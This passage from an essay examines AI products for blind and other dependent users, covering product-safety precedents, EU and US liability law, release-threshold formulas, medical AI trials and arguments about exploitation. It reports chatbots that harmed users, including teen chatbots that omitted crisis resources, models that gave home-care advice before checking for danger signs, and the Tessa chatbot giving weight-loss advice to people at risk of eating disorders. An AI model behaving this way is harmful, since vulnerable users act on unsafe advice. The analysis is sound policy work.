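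Transport Scotland's *Construction, Operation and Maintenance* calls for a barrier around roadworks that a cane can detect, whether or not anyone knows of visually impaired people on the route. It should have a tapping rail no more than 20 centimetres above the ground and another at a height of at least a metre. This is more demanding than the fence the Lords had in mind in Haley's case. Builders also now have measurements to follow, whereas under Haley's case they had to judge what was reasonable.

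### Child-resistant caps

A precaution for one group can make a product worse for another. In 1970, the United States passed a law requiring medicines and many household chemicals to come in packages that are hard for children under five to open but not hard for "normal adults". The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes the results.

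In the child test, researchers gave packages to 200 children, in pairs, aged from three and a half to just over four. If a pair hadn't opened the package after five minutes, the researchers showed them how, mentioned that they could use their teeth, and gave them another five minutes. A package passed if at least 85% of the children failed to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80% still hadn't opened it by the end. For the adult test, the company recruited 100 people aged 18 to 45, and 90 of them had to open the package and close it properly within five minutes for it to pass.

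Nobody over 45 took part, although older people take a lot of medicine and often have weaker hands. Even among 800 people aged 18 to 45, between 22% and 64% considered the packages difficult, depending on the design, and these designs had all passed.

Many people bypassed child-resistant caps at home. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 had left a cap off (42% of them because it was difficult to use), 389 had moved the contents to another container (43% for that reason), and 232 had replaced the cap with an ordinary one (59%). In one study of children who had swallowed medicines by accident, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packages that nobody had closed properly, and another 40% had never been in child-resistant packaging. A cap that an adult can't manage can therefore protect a child less than an easier cap would.

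The commission responded by changing who tested the packages. Under its 1995 rule, most packages must be tested by 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90 of them must open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close it again within one minute. The commission kept the children's pass rates, which are still 85% and 80%, so manufacturers had to find designs that older adults could open but most children couldn't. In a Consumer Product Safety Commission (1995) announcement, chair Ann Brown argued that adults would leave fewer caps off if the caps were easier to use.

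The reform was slow and incomplete. The commission first raised the issue in 1983, and manufacturers had until January 1998 to comply. The commission originally proposed testers aged 60 to 75, but commenters objected that opening times varied so much among people over 70 that the results would be unreliable. Partly for this reason, the final test excluded people over 70, who were likely to struggle most. A package can also pass even if one in ten older testers can't use it.

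The law does give those people a way out. Companies may sell one size of most non-prescription products in an ordinary package, labelled "This package for households without young children", as long as they also sell popular sizes in the resistant kind. Anyone can ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap on a prescription. The person with arthritis keeps access to the medicine and decides whether the exception is safe at home. (The caps mainly protect children from what adults do with medicines, so they raise fewer worries about paternalism than a rule that protects adults from themselves.)

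An AI company could repeat the original mistake by making its app refuse all photos of medicines. The app would give no wrong answers about them, but some blind users would switch to one with fewer safeguards, much as people with stiff hands tipped their tablets into an open jar. The company's error count would fall, but the company wouldn't know whether anyone was safer. Asking users to confirm an answer by tapping the matching words in the photo would protect sighted people but make the app unusable for blind people. The commission's two-sided test would catch both problems, because it measures whether the safeguard stops the harm and whether the people who need the product can still use it.

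### Noisy electric cars

Sometimes it is easier to change every product than to find the people who need the change. Electric and hybrid cars are so quiet at low speeds that a blind person waiting to cross may not hear them. Congress therefore passed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act of 2010, and in 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles*. The rule requires new electric and hybrid cars to make a sound at speeds of up to about 19 miles per hour, above which the tyres and wind are loud enough.

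The agency expected the sound to prevent about 2,400 injuries a year once all such cars had it. It estimated that carmakers would spend roughly $40 million a year, mostly on waterproof speakers, and that the benefit would be worth $250 million to $320 million. The cost works out to around $17,000 per injury prevented. The injury estimate relies largely on comparing how often hybrids and ordinary cars hit people, so it may be too high if hybrids spend more time on busy city streets.

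Most of the people in that estimate can see. The rule began with blind pedestrians, but it also helps cyclists, children and anyone looking at their phone, so it is much easier to justify than a precaution that only one person in 500 would use. The same is probably true of an AI that asks for another photo when a label is blurred, because sighted people also take bad photos. Users also wouldn't have to tell the company about a disability to benefit.

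### European law from December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective one without proving that the company was careless. This will give someone in Europe who took the wrong tablet because of an app a clearer claim. Member states have to apply the directive in national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market from that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Because companies update AI systems so often, courts may have to decide when an updated app counts as a new product.

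A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Article 7 lists factors courts must consider, including the instructions, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to go on learning after release, and "the specific needs of the group of users" for whom the company intends it. For an app intended for blind people, a court would have to consider whether the app is safe for someone who can't look at the box.

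It fits a general chatbot less well, because the company intends the chatbot for everyone. A blind user would have to rely more on the point about foreseeable use, which may be enough. Garg and colleagues' survey showed how many blind people would rely on AI alone for a medicine label, so a company can hardly call this use unforeseeable, even if its help page advises against it. A warning still counts in the company's favour as part of the instructions, and a court may reduce the compensation if the user was at fault. But the company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability.

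The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. If the user shows that a claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user shows that the defect or the link is likely. This could matter a lot to someone who can't say what was in the photo they sent. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

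When a model from one company causes the defect in another company's app, both companies can be liable for the full amount, so the user doesn't have to work out whether the developer or the deployer made the mistake. The exception for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity may leave a gap. A blind person who downloads such a model to keep family letters private may have nobody to claim against.

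The directive covers only death, injury to body or mind, damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. If a voice assistant gives the wrong amount of pesticide to a farmer who can't read, he could claim for damage to his lungs but not to his crop, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for work. Someone fined because an app misread the date on a tax letter couldn't claim under the directive if the fine was the only harm.

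Two other European laws apply before anyone gets hurt. One is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. Article 6 requires companies assessing a consumer product's safety to consider the people who use it, especially the risk to vulnerable consumers such as children, older people and people with disabilities. The regulation also covers products that consumers are likely to use even if the company didn't intend them to, which fits general-purpose chatbots. But its definition of a product refers to an "item" and doesn't mention software, so it applies more clearly to a pair of smart glasses than to an app on its own.

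Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover a chatbot that talked lonely pensioners into risky investments, but it would not cover an app that misread a label, because the app made a mistake rather than exploiting the user's vulnerability.

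Article 9 of the same act is closer to what dependent users need, because it requires developers of "high-risk" systems to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to as late as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An app that describes photos usually isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 9 would protect a blind man when a bank's system scores his loan application but probably not when he uses such an app to read the bank's letter.

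Under the liability directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A company that never considered older or disabled users could therefore find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

### American lawsuits and bills

The United States has no similar law, and people have mostly turned to the courts. The best-known cases concern teenagers. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's suicide against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

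Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves the people suing to share whatever money remains. The technology may still be in use after the company that families could have sued is gone.

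The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to act before harm occurs. It proposes a legal duty for chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, along with safety evaluations and published results. The group reported that, as of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required companies to test chatbots for harm to children or guard against it. Some states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over careless design or inadequate warnings.

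The group supports its case with a test of ChatGPT for Teens by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. In conversations about suicide, eating disorders and losing touch with reality, the chatbot didn't reliably suggest a hotline or a professional. The advocates argue that a legal duty to assess risks would likely have made OpenAI find and fix this problem before release. Outsiders found it just by talking to the product, so a test before release probably could have found it too, though it is hard to know what a company would have done under a different law.

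The proposed duty would cover only children. A blind adult or an elderly widower would still depend on ordinary negligence and product liability claims, though much the same reasoning applies to them. They are also less likely to sue. A parent who finds disturbing messages on a child's phone has evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but someone who takes the wrong tablet because of an app's error and feels ill for two days may never connect the illness with the app. Lawsuits put the least pressure on companies over errors that people don't notice. Those errors are the ones that make dependence dangerous, which is a strong reason to have rules about testing as well as liability.

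### Is advice a product?

A company could object that negligence law and product-safety rules are irrelevant to its AI, because the AI only gives people information. A cap that breaks is a defective product, but we don't usually treat a physical book as defective because it contains bad advice. Making people liable for every mistaken sentence could also discourage them from publishing useful information about health or money.

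Courts have often held that published information is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

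The American judges made an exception for aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool for finding one's position. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. An app that reads medicine labels seems much closer to the compass than to the mushroom book, because a blind user wants the words on the box, not opinions about medicine.

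The widower's question about his dizzy spell is harder, because a book might also contain an answer about side effects. But a book gives every reader the same text, usually not written by its publisher, while the chatbot composes an answer for one man about his own pills. Comparing the chatbot to a pharmacist doesn't help the company either, because a pharmacist who gives careless advice can be liable for negligence. More generally, under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, someone who negligently gives false information can be liable for physical harm to a person who reasonably relies on it.

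So the objection applies mainly to claims that don't require proof of carelessness. In Europe, it has some force even under the new directive. The preamble lists AI systems as an example of software, and therefore as products, but it also states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. An AI's answer could be treated as part of the software or as information, and courts will have to decide which.

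An injured user can avoid much of the problem by suing over the app's design instead of its words. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway allowed the claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. A blind woman could argue that an app was defective because it guessed at a blurred label instead of asking for another photo. The widower could argue that his chatbot should have asked what else he was taking, or given him the number of a night pharmacist.

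## Release thresholds when the alternative is poor

A company that has taken reasonable care over its product still has to decide whether it is good enough to release. That depends heavily on what people would do without it. An app that misreads one label in ten could be well worth having for a blind woman who lives alone and useless to her sighted neighbour, even though its mistakes hurt the blind woman more. But if a helpful friend moves in with her, the same app may do her more harm than good.

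A poor alternative can justify a lower release threshold, as long as the alternative really is poor and the product is better. For medical AI, the evidence that the product is better is much weaker than you would expect from the test scores. A company can also wrong people whom it leaves better off, for example by skipping an improvement that would have cost it almost nothing.

### How many errors are too many

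In *An Answer-Shaped Object*, Charli-Jo (2026) wants people to ask of AI, "Useful compared to what?" She is blind and has worked in assistive technology for four decades. When she asks a chatbot to describe the view from the Eiffel Tower, she compares the answer with nothing, because she can't see the view. Someone who replied to her essay had a better alternative when resetting a guitar processor. ChatGPT gave vague directions and at one point described a different product, but an ordinary text-reading app then read the device's screen well enough to finish the job.

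A short formula makes the comparison explicit. As in the earlier formula about checking, *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, but *c* is now the chance that the user catches the error before acting on it, and *h* is the harm if she doesn't. Let *V* be the value of using the product before counting uncaught errors, and *A* the value of the best alternative. Using the product helps when

*V* − *p*(1 − *c*)*h* > *A*

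so the highest acceptable error rate is

(*V* − *A*) / ((1 − *c*)*h*)

Suppose *V* is 10 points per question and *h* is 100. These numbers and most others in the table are invented, but the blind user's 50% chance of catching an error is close to what Hong and Kacorri measured with groceries.

| | *A* | *c* | Highest acceptable error rate | Expected harm when *p* is 10% | Gain from the app when *p* is 10% |
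|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted user | 9 | 0.9 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Blind user alone | 2 | 0.5 | 16% | 5 | 3 |
| Blind user with a helper | 8 | 0.5 | 4% | 5 | −3 |

When the app is wrong 10% of the time, the blind user who lives alone bears five times as much expected harm as the sighted user. She still gains 3 points per question because her alternative to the app is poor, while the sighted user only breaks even. She would be better off without the app only if it were wrong more than 16% of the time.

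Her limit falls to 4% when she has a human helper. Her eyesight and the app are the same, but she would now lose 3 points each time she asked the app instead of the helper.

Dependence combines a low chance of catching errors with a poor alternative, and these have opposite effects on the limit. If the sighted user caught only half of the errors but kept his good alternative, his limit would drop from 10% to 2%. If he kept his eyesight but lost the alternative, so that *A* was 2, his limit would rise to 80%. Whether dependent users need a higher or a lower threshold therefore depends on the case. If a user has a relative who is always there and reads everything aloud accurately, *A* may be as high as *V*, and even an app that never made a mistake wouldn't help.

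### What the calculation leaves out

The example treats all questions alike. Suppose instead that 90 of the blind woman's 100 questions are about things like soup, where an uncaught error does 10 points of harm, and ten are about medicines, where it does 910. The average harm is still 100, so at an error rate of 10% she still gains 3 points per question overall. But she gains 7.5 points on each soup question and loses 37.5 on each medicine question. If the app declined to answer medicine questions and she handled them as she did before she had it, her average gain would rise to 6.75 points. For medicine questions alone, she gains from using the app only if its error rate is under 2%. Because a single threshold for the whole product can allow these losses, there is good reason to set thresholds by task.

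*V* also falls below 10 as the app gets worse, because a wrong answer is no use even to someone who catches it. If right answers are worth 10 points and wrong ones nothing, the limit for the woman who lives alone falls from 16% to about 13%.

A bigger problem is that companies will have to estimate these numbers, and a company that wants to release its product has a reason to choose estimates that favour release. Suppose it assumes that its blind users have almost no help (*A* = 2), when many of them can sometimes ask a neighbour (*A* = 5). The true limit for those users is 10%, so an app that is wrong 14% of the time would make them worse off while the company believed it was helping. Charli-Jo observes that the people who need the most help may also be the least able to tell when an answer is going wrong. If so, companies will know least about how likely users are to catch errors in the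 group where this matters most.

An average also conceals how the harm arrives. Five points of expected harm could mean a small annoyance every week or a tiny chance of death, and people reasonably care about the difference. (Whether someone who understands the second kind of risk may choose to take it is a question about paternalism.)

The limit is also only the point at which the app stops being better than the alternative. If the company could cut the app's error rate from 15% to 5% at little cost, the benefit to some users at 15% doesn't justify leaving it there.

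### Exemptions for unmet need

American law already accepts weaker evidence for some medical devices when patients have few alternatives. A company normally has to give the Food and Drug Administration reasonable assurance that a high-risk device is safe and effective. Under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, which Congress created in 1990, a company doesn't have to prove effectiveness if the condition affects no more than 8,000 people in the United States a year and no comparable device is on the market. It still has to show that the device won't expose patients to an unreasonable risk and that the "probable benefit" outweighs the risk, taking the alternatives into account.

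This is much the same comparison as in the formula, with safeguards. The label must state that nobody has demonstrated the device's effectiveness for this use. A hospital committee normally must approve its use, and the company generally can't profit from it, although Congress has made exceptions, mainly for children's devices.

The Berlin Heart EXCOR, a pump that keeps children with failing hearts alive until a transplant, shows why such an exemption can be worth having. In Fraser and colleagues' 2012 study, 29% of the 48 children on the pump had a stroke. That rate would be unacceptable if doctors had a good alternative. The usual alternative was a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, typically for only a few weeks. Children on the pump survived much longer than similar children on that machine. The FDA granted the exemption in 2011 and full approval in 2017.

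In 2005, the FDA allowed the Wingspan stent for people with narrowed arteries in the brain who kept having strokes despite taking medicine. The main supporting study had 45 patients and no control group. Chimowitz and colleagues later randomly assigned 451 patients to intensive drug treatment with or without the stent. Within 30 days, 14.7% of the patients with stents had had a stroke or died, compared with 5.8% of those on drugs alone. The researchers stopped enrolling patients in 2011, and the FDA narrowed the permitted use the next year.

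The trial's patients weren't quite the group the exemption covered, and a later study that selected patients more strictly had far fewer complications. But part of the original mistake was underestimating the alternative, intensive drug treatment, which worked better than the researchers had expected. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming its users have nothing else to turn to.

Exemptions can also delay evidence about whether a treatment works. In 2009, the FDA granted one for a brain implant to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Fins and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that this was a misuse, because it let the implant bypass the trials that patients needed. Accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on preliminary evidence and confirm the benefit later, has had similar problems. The FDA approved Makena this way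 in 2011 to prevent premature births. In 2019, a trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

The exemption is justified partly because it is hard to run a large trial for a condition that affects a few thousand people a year. AI companies mostly don't face this problem. A company the size of Be My Eyes could compare its AI with its volunteers on real questions within weeks. If it released a reading app at a lower threshold because users had nothing better, it would be reasonable to require it to publish such a comparison by a fixed date and to withdraw the app for tasks on which it did worse than the volunteers.

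### A machine that outscores doctors

MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system, diagnosed cases more accurately than doctors in two comparisons. It coordinates several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general doctors who could use reference materials were 36% accurate. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Park (2026), in the Korean report *Better Than a Doctor*, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that doctors without reference materials got 22% of them right.

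A patient with such a puzzling illness would normally see a specialist or a team, and Microsoft didn't test either. The general doctors' 36% therefore understates how good the alternative is for a patient who can get to a good hospital. Microsoft argues partly that many people can't get to one. Dominic King, a vice-president for health at Microsoft AI, described the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply as the biggest problem in health care, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outdoes Doctors in Complex Cases* (Sizov, 2026).

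That gap is real, but someone without a doctor also has nobody to examine them, take their blood or type in the results. MAI-DxO was tested on simulated patients whose examination findings and test results were available on request. Its scores are therefore better evidence of what it could add to a clinic than of what it would do for the widower at three in the morning. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

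### What happens when patients do the talking

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models identified the right condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but that people who had to describe the scenarios to the same models themselves identified it less than 34.5% of the time. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that these people did no better than a control group without AI.

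The formula needs this comparison because the control group's results show roughly what *A* is. These models added little or nothing for these participants. But the participants weren't ill, and they presumably had more education and better internet access than many people who have no doctor. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of medical knowledge wasn't what limited the older ones.

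Hua and colleagues found signs of the same weakness in July 2026. They wrote four conversations that began with a vague, misspelled complaint and revealed the danger only later. In one, which opened with "leg sore maybe pulled it", the patient turned out to have a swollen calf after a long journey and to be taking hormonal contraception, which together suggest a blood clot. They sent the messages to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and nine of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models suggested treating the sore leg as a muscle strain.

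In another conversation, a patient blamed food poisoning for her vomiting. She actually had diabetes and had skipped her insulin, which can be fatal. None of the models asked about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply. They did much better once patients revealed an unsafe plan, such as sleeping it off, and corrected eight of nine such plans. But this only helps patients who continue the conversation, and someone who feels sick may stop reading when given a page of advice about toast and bananas.

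Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask the few most important questions before giving advice. None of the 12 first replies now began with home care, although only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines in its first reply. The test used four invented cases with one run of each, so it can't show how often this happens in practice, but it does show that a company can change part of a chatbot's behaviour with a few sentences.

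### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

AI could do better where a health worker does the typing. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of college training provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them a tool called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if all seems well, yellow for moderate concerns, or red for a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on.

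In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing officers who had the tool with officers who didn't. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes judged that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but this difference could be due to chance.

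A randomised trial followed in 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the AI group had slightly fewer failures, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

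Officers with the tool did write better notes and treatment plans. Experts who reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the estimated 15 cents that clinics saved on antibiotics. Individual patients may also have benefited greatly. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a seriously ill child home if the tool hadn't prompted her to look again.

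The trial found no sign that the tool hurt patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harms. Penda already checked its officers' work regularly, so even without the tool its patients had better care than many Kenyans do. The tool might help more in a clinic with less supervision.

A study in Nigeria gives reason to doubt that better notes mean better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers at two clinics to write a care plan for each patient, read an AI's comments and revise the plan (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*). A doctor then examined and treated the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients. University doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined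 the patients saw little or no improvement.

The AI could work only with what the health worker had noticed and written down, so when those notes were wrong, it could still make a plan more consistent with them. The health workers followed about a third of its suggestions, but they were hardly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's, even though the researchers had trained them to treat the advice as possibly flawed. If trained workers with the patient in front of them have such trouble filtering advice, a patient alone probably won't do better.

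### People with no clinician at all

The case for a lower threshold is strongest for people who have nobody to ask, but there is hardly any evidence about them. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of whom lived in rural areas. The chatbot took spoken questions and could work with a poor connection. Everyone used it, and half first watched short videos explaining how. Those who watched the videos scored higher on understanding their health needs, averaging 2.95 against 2.34, and the gain was larger for people aged 40 or over.

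The trial by Li and colleagues shows that teaching people to use a chatbot helps, but not that using one is better than going without. It had no group receiving ordinary care, partly because there were too few doctors to provide it. Participants rated the chatbot as more useful than their usual care, but people often like advice that doesn't improve health, as the health workers in Nigeria did.

Researchers could have run a comparison despite the lack of doctors. If ordinary care in a village means asking a pharmacist or waiting to feel better, one group can do that and be offered the chatbot afterwards. *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, a trial registered to run in the mountains of Guizhou province from August 2026 to September 2028, will test an AI app for village doctors, many of whom are ageing and have little formal training. It should show whether the app changes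 the care these doctors give, but it won't cover people with no village doctor.

Evidence on what people do after talking to a chatbot is also scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of symptom-checking chatbots mostly asked people what they intended to do and didn't observe whether they followed the advice or went to a doctor. Two patients could find a chatbot equally helpful at the time, even if it talked one out of a needless visit and the other out of a necessary one.

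### The argument from "better than nothing"

People often defend a flawed product for dependent users on the grounds that it is better than nothing. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Without the product, its users would have nothing.
2. The product leaves them better off than that, errors included.
3. The company has no duty to offer them anything.
4. If it may offer nothing, then an offer that leaves people better off can't be wrong.
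5. So the company may release the product.

Few users have no alternative to the AI. A blind person may be able to call a volunteer or wait for a friend. The woman with the two medicine boxes could leave both shut until morning, which would be fine if she wanted a hay fever tablet but dangerous if she needed a heart drug. Because waiting is also an alternative, a company that wants to set *A* close to zero should have to show that waiting is bad for most of the people it has in mind.

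A product can also leave users better off on average and still make some much worse off. If GPT-4.1 failed on 43% of a blind man's photos because of his tremor, and each failure did as much harm as an error in the worked example, he would lose 13.5 points per question compared with having almost no help.

No company has to build an app for blind people, but Goodin would hold the company responsible for its users once they depended on it. Switching the app off could then leave them worse off than if it had never existed. A public health service, by contrast, may owe people a doctor from the start. If so, it can't defend a bad chatbot by pointing out that they would otherwise have no care.

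### Can a helpful offer be wrong?

Suppose the users would otherwise have nothing, the product helps all of them, and the company was free not to release it. It seems to follow that the company did nothing wrong by releasing it. In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined the principle behind this reasoning, which he called the nonworseness claim. It holds that if I have a right not to deal with you at all, it can't be morally worse for me to make a deal that benefits us both, that you agree to, and that harms nobody else.

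It would be strange to blame a company that sells blind people a mediocre reading app more than the thousands of companies that never considered them. Harsh criticism might also discourage companies from making products for blind people, which would leave them with fewer options.

Exploitation is the most familiar example of how a company can wrong people while making them better off. Suppose a company offers blind people a free reading app on the condition that it may keep their bank letters and pregnancy test photos and sell what it learns. They accept because no other app works as well. Everyone gains, and the company had no obligation to build the app, but most people would still say it took unfair advantage of users who had no comparable alternative.

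Jeremy Snyder explains this kind of intuition in *Needs Exploitation* (2008). We all have a general duty to help people in need, but we can usually choose whom to help and how. When someone comes to depend on us for basic needs, Snyder argues, the duty becomes a specific one to that person, and it limits how much we may gain at their expense. On this account, the company could have chosen not to enter the relationship, but once in it, the company may not set whatever terms it likes. A defender of the nonworseness claim can reply that users are still better off with the app on bad terms than without it. That is a good argument against banning the app if the company would then withdraw it, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair.

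Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) raises a difficulty that doesn't involve profit. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. You may save both, and you may also do nothing, since nobody has to give up their arms for strangers. But it seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. So an option can be wrong even when doing nothing is permissible and would leave the people in need no better off.

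A company that releases a chatbot has already paid most of the cost of helping. If it knows that a few sentences of instructions would make the chatbot ask about danger signs before recommending toast and bananas, it can't justify leaving them out by saying that it didn't have to offer a chatbot. The same reasoning applies to the failure to read Braille that Karamolegkou and colleagues largely fixed with a single graphics processor. It doesn't apply to a safeguard that would double the product's price, because saving the second child in Horton's example requires no extra sacrifice.

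If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems that someone who won't save both should save neither, which is terrible for the child who would have lived. Horton answers that you may do nothing only if you are unwilling to make the sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you ought to save both. Likewise, a company that is willing to release a chatbot ought to release the version with the instructions, and withdrawing the chatbot to escape criticism would be no improvement.

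A regulator can't rely on this answer, because it has to account for what companies will actually do. Banning the worse chatbot gets users a better one if the company can add the instructions in an afternoon, but demanding a nurse on every call leaves users with no chatbot if the company responds by quitting the country. To choose a good threshold, the regulator needs to know how much an improvement would cost as well as how much it would help.

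### Placebos for pregnant women

In the 1990s, researchers argued fiercely over whether to judge a treatment against the care poor people already get or against the best treatment available. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that a long course of the drug zidovudine cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25% to 8%. The drug cost around $800 per mother and baby, far more than most poor countries could afford. Researchers then tested shorter, cheaper courses in developing countries, and many of these trials gave the control group a placebo rather than the long course.

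Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe condemned the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They counted 15 in which some or all of the women would get no HIV drugs, and argued that the researchers should have compared the short course with the long one, which was already known to work. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed two of the American agencies that paid for such research, defended the placebo because women in these countries normally got no treatment. If a short course had done worse than the long one, a health ministry still wouldn't have known whether the short course was worth buying. In a trial of about 400 women in Thailand, the short course halved the rate of infection, from 18.9% with the placebo to 9.4%.

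That result was useful to poor countries, but getting it meant that some babies in the placebo group caught a virus that a known drug would probably have protected them from. The philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2000 that "the local standard of care" can mean either the care people in a place actually get or the care experts think they should get, which were very different in many poor countries.

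*A* has the same ambiguity. To predict whether the widower will gain from a chatbot tonight, we should compare it with the care he can actually get while his doctor's surgery is shut. To judge the health service that shut the night line, we should compare the chatbot with the care the service ought to have provided. A company can fairly use the first comparison to show that it is helping him, but less fairly if it persuaded the health service to close the line, or if it sells a better version of the chatbot in richer places and could offer him that one for the same price.

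### When a cheap tool replaces a better service

A product can also lower the value of the alternative. In the worked example, a blind user with a helper gets 8 points per question from asking the helper. The app is worth only 5 to her when it is wrong 10% of the time, so she ignores it. Suppose the charity that pays the helper stops because the app is nearly free. She drops from 8 points to 5. Someone evaluating the app a year later would compare her 5 points with the 2 she would now get without it, and conclude that the app helps her.

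The nonworseness claim doesn't apply to this kind of release, because it covers only deals that harm nobody else, and here people who never wanted the app lose their helpers. The release may still do more good than harm overall. Each blind user who had no helper gains 3 points from the app, and each one who loses a helper loses 3, so the total rises as long as fewer than half of the users had a helper. But those who gain can't share their gains with those who lose, and the charity could often avoid the loss by keeping the helpers for questions the app handles badly.

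Something close to this happened at the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States. In 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues published a trial of Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, in 700 women at high risk of developing one. Those who used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The next year, the association decided to close its telephone helpline, where staff and volunteers had talked to callers for more than 20 years, but keep offering Tessa. Within days of the news, the association had to take Tessa down because the chatbot was giving users advice on losing weight, including counting calories.

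The association said that it had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline. But people who would have called the helpline that summer were left with the chatbot, until it was withdrawn too. The trial had tested a scripted version of Tessa, before the company that ran it added generative AI. It showed only that Tessa was better than waiting, and nobody had compared the chatbot with the people who answered the helpline.

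## Withholding a product for the user's own good

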